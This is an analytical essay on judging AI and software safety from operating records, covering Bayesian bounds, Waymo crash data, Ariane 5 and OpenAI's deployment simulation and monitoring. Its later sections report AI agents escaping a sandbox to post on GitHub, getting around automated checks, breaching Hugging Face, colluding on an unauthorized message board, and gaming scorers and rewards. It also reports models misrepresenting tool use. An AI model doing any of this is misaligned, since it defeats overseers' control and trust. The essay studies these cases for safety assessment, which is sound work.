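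An observer can justify more confidence from the same test only by starting with more. Littlewood and Strigini worked out what someone must already believe to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure. In one of their examples, the person must have put that chance at 46% before the test, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

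This makes the conclusion depend heavily on the prior, and few assessors can defend a complete one. An engineer may have good reason to be 90% sure that a system meets its design goal but no idea how to spread the other 10% over the worse possibilities. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs that the assessor can defend. The assessor then adopts the most pessimistic conclusion that follows from any prior consistent with those beliefs.

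Zhao and colleagues illustrated it with driverless cars. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had asked how far such cars must drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so the zero-failure bound requires 275 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues imagined a company that aims to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and an assessor who is 90% confident before road testing that it has succeeded.

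In the worst case consistent with that belief, the car has a 90% chance of only just meeting its goal and a 10% chance of being very slightly worse than a human driver. The odds that it meets the goal are then 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Roughly doubling the odds takes 69 million clean miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9, which must improve by a factor of 171. That takes 476 million clean miles.

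For the assessor with 90% confidence, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion under Zhao and colleagues' formula. The increase is so large because they assume that no car can do better than one death in a quadrillion miles. A pessimist can then suppose that the car, if it is good, is that good. Such a car would almost never have killed anyone, so the death is strong evidence that the car is bad. An assessor who could rule out such an implausibly safe car would need fewer miles.

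Whether a prior is pessimistic also depends on the claim being assessed. Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the most pessimistic prior for one claim, such as a limit on the failure rate, is generally not the most pessimistic for another, such as the chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands. An assessor who reuses a prior because it was conservative for one claim may be too optimistic about another.

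### When more successes lower confidence

The calculations so far assume that the result of each mile or test is independent of the others. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, examined what happens if the assessor isn't sure of that assumption. Results may tend to repeat because the inputs come in long easy stretches, or because the program that checks for failures is broken and passes everything. They found that if the assessor has even a small doubt about independence, further successes can eventually lower confidence in the system.

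A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose the requirement is at most one failure in 10,000 demands, and an assessor is 75% confident that the system meets a stricter goal of one in 100,000. The assessor gives a 24% chance that the system slightly misses the requirement and the test works, and a 1% chance that it misses the requirement and the test can't reveal failures. After 50,000 clean results, the first of these possibilities is almost ruled out, and confidence that the system meets the requirement has risen to about 97%. After 500,000, that confidence has dropped to 34%, because even a system that just met the stricter goal should have failed about five times by then, while a broken test would still show no failures.

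The drop in confidence comes from assuming that a good system only just meets its goal. Some simple reactor protection software, for example, might instead have no faults at all, in which case it would never fail. Salako and Zhao show that when this is possible, confidence keeps rising, although it levels off below certainty. They don't extend this exception to driverless cars, whose machine-learning software nobody can expect to be fault-free, and it is hard to see how large AI models could qualify either.

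Even a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the assurance they provide. In one of their examples, a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound on its chance of failure is about 1 in 21,000. With a 0.35% prior chance that the results are positively correlated, the bound rises to 1 in 10.

A few failures can help, because they show that the test can detect them. Instead of waiting for real failures, testers can plant known ones and see whether the checker catches them. This addresses doubt about the test more directly than another 100,000 successes would.

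### Waymo's 271 million miles

When Kalra and Paddock published their estimate, 275 million miles seemed out of reach for a test program. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has almost covered that distance in ordinary service. Its *Safety Impact* page reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives a total of 170.7 million at the end of 2025. At the average pace of those six months, the cars would have passed 275 million in July.

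Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers, regardless of who was at fault:

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the benchmark rate. Even the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate, about 0.03 per million miles, is a seventh of the human rate. Waymo has therefore driven enough miles to judge its safety on serious injuries, unless the comparison is badly flawed.

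At the national human rate, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths, so even a perfect record would fall just short of the 95% standard for deaths alone. Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, and its record isn't perfect if every fatal crash involving one of its cars counts. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Hardly anyone would blame the Waymo, but the benchmark also counts human drivers' crashes regardless of fault. One death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and two raise it to about 580 million. The national rate is also an imperfect comparison because it includes freeways and country roads.

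The comparison depends heavily on how Waymo builds the human benchmark. Waymo starts with crashes that police recorded in the same areas and estimates of the miles people drove there. It counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most. People don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the benchmark for injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, still almost four times Waymo's. Waymo doesn't make this adjustment for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those benchmarks probably slightly understate the human rates.

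The average human driver may be too easy a standard, since the average includes old cars without modern safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* recounts a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that also compared Waymo with people driving the latest cars. Waymo's bodily injury claims were 92% less frequent than those of drivers in general and 90% less frequent than those of people driving the latest cars, so the age of the cars explains very little of the gap.

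Empty taxis may matter more, because they have nobody inside to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's taxis carry no passenger for nearly half their miles in California. But the lack of passengers can't explain why injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93% below the benchmark and those involving cyclists were 86% below it.

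Outside researchers have found a smaller difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, studied roughly 50 million miles and found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, at 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Austin was an exception, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). But Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than the benchmark, so the answer seems to depend on which crashes one counts.

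Waymo's estimated safety advantage has been fairly stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts an earlier study that found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, and the current estimate is 82% over 271 million miles. The 38-fold increase in mileage hardly changed the estimate, but it allowed comparisons of rarer and more serious crashes. Waymo's software and service areas also changed during that time, so treating all 271 million miles as one test assumes that evidence carries over from version to version.

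The average also conceals large differences between types of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 expected from the benchmark, but its 88 front-to-rear collisions were only 48% below the expected 169. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) had already separated crashes into eleven types, which makes such differences visible, but none of these types includes failures that cause no crash.

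In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses with their lights flashing and stop arms extended. The Austin school district had reported about 20 cases since the start of the school year, several of them after Waymo had released a fix. The cars hit no children, so these trips added miles but no injuries to the safety record. One human driver's carelessness doesn't make other drivers careless, but Waymo's cars all ran much the same software, so they were all prone to the same mistake.

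This kind of fault is better measured per stopped school bus encountered than per mile. Suppose a car meets 100 stopped school buses in a million miles and illegally passes five of them. Five violations per million miles may sound tolerable, even though the car has a 5% chance of driving past children getting off a bus each time it meets one. To show with 95% confidence that a repaired car illegally passes fewer than one in 1,000 stopped buses, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation, which would take 30 million miles at the encounter rate in this example.

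## What does the record of one version show about the next?

Strictly speaking, a car with repaired software is a new system that has driven no miles. Few people would disregard the miles driven before the repair, since a typical repair leaves most of the program unchanged. AI developers change much more between releases. Training a new model can change all of the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, and afterwards nobody can list which faults were removed and which were added.

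The reliability growth models described earlier follow one system as it loses its faults, so they do not describe a falling incident rate across releases. Daniels and Tudor, like the UK nuclear industry, hold that a statistical claim about software covers only the version tested. They also point out that 10,000 hours without a failure are much stronger evidence of reliability than 10,000 hours with ten failures and ten fixes. Both leave no known faults, but in the second case the next 10,000 hours will probably bring new failures.

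Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give figures for four successive ChatGPT models. They used AI graders to count replies that OpenAI's rules forbid. These are the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Forbidden content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
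| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent crime | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with other crime | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Graphic violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

Only two of the nine rates fell with every release, and one rose with every release. Across the nine categories and three model changes, the rate fell 13 times and rose 14 times. GPT-5.1 also introduced a failure mode that nobody had been tracking, "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and then behaves as if it had searched for something.

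Differences between the models don't explain all of this, because users' requests and OpenAI's standing instructions to its models also changed. In a typical category, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. Still, hardly any of these rows look like a growth curve.

### Proven in use

Industrial safety standards let a record carry over only under narrow conditions. Under IEC 61508, a supplier can argue that a component is "proven in use" instead of showing that its developers followed the standard's design rules. The argument covers only design mistakes. Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software* lists requirements the supplier must still meet, such as calculating the rate of random hardware failures.

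For software, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) restricts the argument from operating history to the two lowest of the standard's four safety levels. A supplier can't use this argument for a stricter level, however long the history is. The second level covers systems that may fail on between one demand in 1,000 and one in 100. The standard's guidance for that level is 3,000 failure-free demands for 95% confidence, which matches the zero-failure formula given earlier.

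The supplier must also have a description of the software that covers its previous use. In its guide *Use of Trusted and Verified Software Elements*, the consultancy Risknowlogy asks for the exact version, build and configuration, along with records of exposure, failures and the mix of demands. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2021) lists firmware revision records among the evidence. If the new conditions of use differ from the old ones, engineers have to analyze and test the effects. IEC warns that even then, hidden internal states can make the same software behave differently on the same inputs.

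Under these rules, GPT-5.1's record would not have counted as evidence in an assessment of GPT-5.2. The record would have become doubtful evidence even about GPT-5.1 whenever OpenAI changed that model's standing instructions, because those instructions are part of its configuration.

### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

That seems too strict, because an assessor can learn something from a predecessor's record. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out how much in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. Their typical case is a nuclear plant that replaces its safety protection system with a newer one that does the same job in the same place. Some regulators already make such comparisons. French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as the old one. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified route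 for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, but neither rule specifies how much the old record should count.

The belief that the assessor needs is a stated confidence that the new system fails no more often than the old one. Suppose that this confidence is 90%, and that the assessor is 99% sure, from the old system's record, that it failed on at most one demand in 1,000. If both beliefs are right, the new system also fails on at most one demand in 1,000. The chance that at least one of them is wrong could be as high as 11%. Conservative Bayesian inference assumes the worst, which is that the new system always fails in those cases. The expected chance of failure on the next demand is then

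0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 0.11

Clean tests of the new system quickly rule out such extreme possibilities. In the table below, the 90% column gives results from Littlewood and colleagues, and the 50% column applies their formula to a less confident assessor. The last column is for an observer who has no evidence from an old system and initially treats every failure probability as equally plausible.

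| Clean tests of the new system | Expected chance of failure, 90% sure it is no worse | Expected chance of failure, 50% sure it is no worse | Expected chance of failure, no old system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 51% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.129% | 0.100% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.103% | 0.010% |

The old record helps most when engineers have barely tested the new system. Without it, an observer would need about 190 clean tests to reach the 0.51% estimate that the more confident assessor reaches after ten. By 1,000 tests, the old record no longer helps.

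The assessor's figure also never drops below one in 1,000, the bound for the old system, because neither belief requires the assessor to assign any probability to the new system being better than that. The observer in the last column reaches a lower figure only because they gave very low failure rates some weight from the start. An assessor can remove this limit by defending a real chance that the old system had no faults, but that is very hard to do for large AI models.

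Littlewood and colleagues show that the shortcut of using everything known about the old system's failure probability as the starting point for the new one is optimistic, even though it looks cautious when the new system can't be worse.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the old system was equally likely to fail once in 10 demands or once in 10,000. If the same two possibilities apply to the new system, 100 tests without a failure almost rule out the worse one, and the assessor should expect about one failure in 9,700 demands. Now suppose the developers' improvements have changed the worse possibility to one failure in 100 demands. The new system is at least as good as the old one in either case, but even the worse version would pass 100 tests more than a third of the time. After 100 clean tests, the assessor should therefore expect about one failure in 360 demands. AI developers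 may produce a similar effect when they train away the failures their tests reveal, because the remaining failures are the ones those tests seldom catch.

For AI models, the confidence in improvement is hard to justify. Based on OpenAI's nine categories alone, a new release is about as likely to raise a given rate as to lower it, so the confidence would be near 50%. A developer may have better evidence about a particular release, but it needs that evidence for each serious failure mode, not just for the overall rate.

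Logs don't always distinguish between kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a driverless car's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real hazard. They found that if the log merges these two failures, an assessor can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even while trying to use the data cautiously.

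Some assessors in the nuclear industry treat old and new systems as products of one development process. They use past systems to estimate how failure rates vary among its products, then apply that estimate to the next one. Anthropic argues in roughly this way about Claude Mythos Preview, treating the good behavior of earlier models as evidence about how the company builds models. But the sample size is the number of models, not the number of conversations. Suppose four models in a row have turned out safe. An observer who began by treating every success rate for the process as equally plausible should still give the fifth a one-in-six chance of being unsafe.

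### The same system in new conditions

A similar problem arises when the system stays the same but its surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, imagine a driverless car that has driven in one city through autumn and winter without a failure and will now drive there in spring and summer. Difficult situations, such as wet roads or darkness in heavy traffic, make up 14% of the situations it encounters in the colder months and 9% in the warmer ones. The assessor is therefore 90% confident that the warmer months are no more dangerous.

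For each half of the year, the assessor is also 80% confident that the car fails in at most one situation in 10,000. After 200 clean trials in the warmer months and none in winter, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the car fails in at most one situation in 1,000 during the warmer months. Adding 1,000 clean winter trials raises this only to about 89.9%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate that these 1,000 trials can stand in for about 120 in the warmer months.

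Further winter trials add less and less confidence, which levels off at a limit set by the assessor's starting beliefs, because no amount of winter driving can settle whether summer is more dangerous. The example also holds the car's software fixed, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to later work. A developer who releases a new AI model for new uses changes both the software and the conditions in which it operates.

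### Replaying old conversations through a new model

An old model's conversations may be more useful than its failure count for judging its successor. OpenAI reuses them in a method called Deployment Simulation, which keeps the old operational profile and changes only the model. Researchers sample recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. AI graders count known kinds of misbehavior in these replies, and an automated audit searches for new kinds. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic to check the simulation's forecast.

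Williams and colleagues tested it with about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, drawn from the four GPT-5 models. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior for GPT-5.4. They revised the forecasts after the model's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the models. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

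In the 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times, compared with 7 for OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before. A simpler alternative is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this assumption in only 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine where it changed less.

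Two categories show how mixed the results were:

| Misbehavior, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, the simulation detected a threefold deterioration that was not apparent from the older model's record. In the second, it predicted a fall but the rate rose, and its estimate was off by a factor of 21, so a developer would have done better to use the old rate.

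Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, including how tools behaved. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging because engineers can improve the copy. It also suggests that the mix of conversations didn't change much between these models. Williams and colleagues caution that this may not hold after a sudden expansion in what a model can do.

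OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

Replaying old conversations can reveal some new failure modes but not others. Williams and colleagues found in hindsight that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that behavior was fairly common. They found no new type of failure in GPT-5.4's real traffic, though their test could rule out only types that occur in more than about three replies per 100,000, and it assumed that the audit notices any type that appears at least ten times. Replaying more old conversations won't reveal a failure that depends on a new tool or ability those conversations never call for. The graders can also detect some kinds of deception only while models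 reason in readable text.

One advantage of the replayed conversations is that models seldom recognize them as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and nearly all conventional tests. Outsiders can apply the method to public conversations, though less accurately. Williams and colleagues' estimates were off by an average factor of 2.4 with a public collection from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data.

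Agents are harder to replay, because an unreleased model with working tools could delete real files or leak real data. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools, drawing on 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. When that model had enough background material, an AI judge did no better than chance at telling the simulated sessions from real ones. The simulations, run before GPT-5.5 was released, showed it to be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

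### Agents that break fewer rules

Over a longer period and across several companies, agents have improved much more in some ways than in others. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One set of 165 tasks required web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In another 26 tasks, the agent worked in customer service for an airline, where it could change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers ran each task five times, and also reworded the instructions and made tools fail on purpose.

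In the airline tasks, the most recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones. The rules required agents, for example, to verify customers' identities and charge the right amount. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation, and serious violations were rare.

Their overall reliability score rose slightly over the same 24 months, while accuracy improved far more. The score leaves out rule violations and averages three other properties: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with small disturbances, and states confidence that matches its results. The score improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the others.

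Consistency was a particular weakness. If an agent completes a task with probability p, Rabanser and colleagues give it a consistency score of

(2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 for consistency, while one that succeeds 80% of the time scores only 0.36. Models that could do a task often failed when they tried it again, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Merely rephrasing the instructions also made many models do worse. Newer models judged their overall chances of success better, but on the general tasks they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

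These results give little support for expecting the next model to be more dependable in general, even though rule violations alone show a strong trend. That trend is also weak evidence about serious violations. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their average because an agent can behave well 99% of the time and do catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. Even if a model broke no rules in five runs of all 26 airline tasks, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate would be 2.3%, assuming that repeated runs of the same task are independent and that the AI judge missed nothing.

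## What happens when abilities or conditions of use change?

Software that has barely changed can also fail in new conditions. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance software was taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. On 4 June 1996, it failed about 37 seconds into Ariane 5's first flight, and the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry board's report, sets out the chain of events. The rocket carried two identical guidance units, one a backup, which measured its orientation and movement. Each unit ran a routine to align its sensors before launch. The routine was useless after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because engineers on earlier Ariane rockets had wanted to restart an interrupted countdown quickly. They used that feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but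 its engineers left it in, presumably because they saw no reason to change software that worked.

One number in the routine depended on the rocket's horizontal speed, and the program converted it to a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 had a much higher horizontal speed early in its flight than Ariane 4, so the number grew too large and the active unit shut down. The backup ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then processed the failed unit's error code as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

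Engineers had looked for this kind of overflow and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected because they thought physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep the values small enough. There is no evidence that they checked this assumption against any flight path, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's path out of the unit's specification. Nobody tested the unit on that path, although a ground test with simulated signals was possible. Lions concluded that there was "a definite risk in assuming" that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit. The board also criticized the project's habit of treating software as correct until someone found a fault in it.

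Ariane 5 is an example of a regime change, meaning a change in a system or its use after which the earlier record no longer describes the process producing failures. Its guidance unit met speeds it had never met before, whereas the driverless car that moved from winter to summer still met familiar situations in a different mix. The European Space Agency's summary, *Ariane 501* (1996), mentions thousands of corrections during tests and reviews, and a chart of them might well have looked like healthy reliability growth. But the tests did not resemble the real flight closely enough to reveal the guidance unit's fault.

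### Failure modes that the old conditions never trigger

The rate of a single failure mode is

f × q

where f is how often the triggering conditions arise and q is the chance that the system fails when they do. Suppose Ariane 4 had flown 3,000 times without losing its guidance. The zero-failure formula would put f × q below one in 1,000 for Ariane 4 flights, with 95% confidence. But f was zero on those flights, so the record was compatible with any value of q, including 1. On Ariane 5, f and q were both close to 1.

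A failure mode that never occurs under the old conditions adds nothing to the failure log, so a growth curve fitted to the log looks the same whether or not the mode exists. Collecting more data under those conditions doesn't help. Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case bound doesn't help either, because it holds only while each fault's failure rate stays the same.

Successful debugging can make a low failure rate more misleading. A program might have 100 faults, of which ordinary use triggers 90 and only unusually high speeds trigger the other ten. After enough testing at ordinary speeds, engineers will have removed nearly all of the 90 and none of the ten. The failure rate will then be close to zero, but most of the remaining faults will appear only when conditions change.

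Statisticians can test an incident log for a sudden rise in the failure rate. Suppose an AI agent normally causes one incident a day, and a change in its use triples that rate. An analyst can keep a running estimate of the odds that the rate has tripled. Each incident multiplies the odds by 3, because incidents are three times as likely at the higher rate. Each day that passes multiplies them by e^(−2), or about 0.135, because more incidents should have occurred if the rate had tripled. A typical day at the higher rate brings three incidents, so it raises the odds by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 0.135, or about 3.7. If the analyst waits for evidence of 1,000 to 1 to avoid false alarms, the alarm will come after a little over five days and about 16 incidents.

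The analyst could accept weaker evidence and raise the alarm sooner, but this would also produce more false alarms. However the test is set, it can't raise the alarm before the first failure. If nobody has seen that kind of failure before, one may be enough to raise the alarm, as long as someone recognizes it as new. Waiting for a first failure is acceptable when the failure is a misfiled document, but the first failure on Ariane 5 destroyed the rocket.

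Engineers can get an earlier warning by watching the conditions of use instead of the failures. Lions noted that a written statement of the guidance unit's operating limits would have revealed the mismatch with Ariane 5's flight path, which was known years before the launch. Checking for such mismatches is much harder with AI agents because nobody has a full list of the conditions that matter, but anyone can measure one of them, how long the agents work on a task.

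### Longer tasks

Suppose a developer makes its agent ten times less likely to cause an incident at any given step, and customers then give it tasks that are 100 times longer:

| | Earlier agent | Later agent |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per step | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Steps per task | 50 | 5,000 |
| Incidents per task | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |

The agent is now less likely to cause an incident at each step, but a customer who gives it a task is ten times as likely to have one as before. To keep the risk per task the same, the developer would have needed to cut the risk per step to one in 10 million. Risk per task rises whenever the number of steps in a task grows by a larger factor than the risk per step falls.

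Both rates are correct. If one long task replaces 100 short ones, the average number of incidents for the same amount of work falls from 0.05 to 0.005, so the customer is better off. If customers run as many tasks as before and each is 100 times longer, they will see ten times as many incidents. Someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone overnight should look at the risk for the whole night's work.

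The calculation also assumes that every step is equally risky. But OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Later steps may therefore be riskier than early ones, in which case a rate measured on short tasks would be too low for long ones.

Past incident rates can also mislead when a newer model is more persistent. OpenAI reports that when its earlier models reached the limits of their closed test environment, they stopped and returned to the user, while a newer one often kept trying to get past those limits. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of success. An agent that gives up after one attempt gets through 0.1% of the time, but an agent that makes 1,000 attempts gets through 63% of the time, even though the barrier is no weaker. In a log of the first agent's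 behavior, the barrier would hold 99.9% of the time, but that rate would be of little use for predicting how often the second agent gets through. An agent that learns from its failed attempts will probably succeed even more often.

### OpenAI from March to July 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. An AI model reviews each session after it ends, including the agent's written reasoning, and passes suspicious cases to people. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that the system covered tens of millions of trajectories (the full sequences of steps agents take on single tasks) over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were trying to provoke bad behavior. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for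 cases such as coherent scheming, in which a model secretly works toward its own goals.

This is a large clean record. Even 20 million trajectories without a highest-severity case would put the 95% upper bound on the rate of such cases at about one in 7 million, if the trajectories were independent and the monitor missed nothing. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet measure with confidence how much the monitor missed. The record also covers only one period, so it can't show whether misbehavior is rising or falling.

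In the moderate alerts, agents were sometimes too eager to get around restrictions to finish a task. One agent that was denied access tried several workarounds before it settled on a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this behavior and rewrote them. Similar incidents then became less frequent but didn't disappear.

On July 20 OpenAI published its account of the more persistent model. The company had built it to work alone for very long periods, and it had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. In one case, staff told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but its exercise came with instructions to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its closed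 environment and posted the results on GitHub. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and openly explained that it was getting around an automated check.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better, and added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can stop it midway. OpenAI thought it necessary to monitor the whole trajectory because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would have approved. It then restored limited access.

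A day after that account appeared, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) treats this as a separate incident. OpenAI (2026) explained that it was testing the agents' hacking skills internally and had reduced their usual tendency to refuse such work. The agents were not supposed to have direct internet access but found a way to reach the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into some of OpenAI's systems.

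The agents had set up an unauthorized message board to share what they found. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups that studied the incident, counted about 1,200 agents on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Most of them already knew how to produce the answers without solving the exercises. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. But OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

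### What the March record covered

It is tempting to put March and July side by side and conclude that the clean record was worthless. But the two periods had very little in common:

| | March record | July breach |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Coding agents in use inside OpenAI up to March | Mainly a research prototype from training runs that began in May and June, with some involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol |
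| Work | Coding for OpenAI's staff | Hacking exercises, some of which may have no solution |
| Safeguards | Those of standard internal use | Reduced on purpose for the test |
| Monitoring | More than 99.9% of coding traffic | No monitoring of the agents' reasoning |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms the last row. The company was monitoring many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the tests in which the breach occurred. The March record therefore did not cover tests of that kind. It may still accurately describe coding agents in March, and it failed as a predictor only when applied to stronger models in a different setting.

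The setting mattered a great deal. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the systems around it during the same hacking exercises. That rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. The tasks mattered too. The 198 of 898 exercises that OpenAI's models had never solved before the incident made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. The agents that did the most reasoning were the main drivers of the attack. An agent that helps an employee fix a program rarely faces an impossible task with an enormous budget for attempting it.

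The paused model is a fairer test of the March record because OpenAI's own staff used it too. It differed mainly in being more persistent. The earlier models had evidently behaved well partly because they gave up early, and a count of severe incidents could not have distinguished that from respect for the rules. The blogger thezvi argues that a model that knowingly searches for a way out is already a serious problem, even if it doesn't find one. On that view, the weaker models' failed attempts were the most informative part of the record.

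The roughly 1,000 moderate alerts were a better guide to what happened in July than the absence of severe ones. The coding agent that looked for ways around a denied request and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were both trying too hard to finish a task. But the alerts could not show how far agents would go once they became more skilled and persistent and began to work together.

Other evidence gave some warning. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, writes that expert assessments and tests of hacking ability had led the research group Epoch AI to expect that the best models could carry out such an attack. Unlike incident counts, those tests measure what a model can do. OpenAI also later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the prototype and found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings and communicated without permission as training went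 on. Some of them earned rewards by cheating, which probably strengthened the habit.

### When does a first failure come cheaply enough to learn from?

OpenAI argues for what it calls iterative deployment. It says no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, so a developer should give a new model to a few users, watch closely and be ready to pause. The developer can then use any failures to improve the tests and safeguards before giving more people access. This is a serious answer to the problem behind the Ariane 5 failure. If the old record can't reveal a failure mode, someone has to run the system in the new conditions, and it makes sense to start with a few users.

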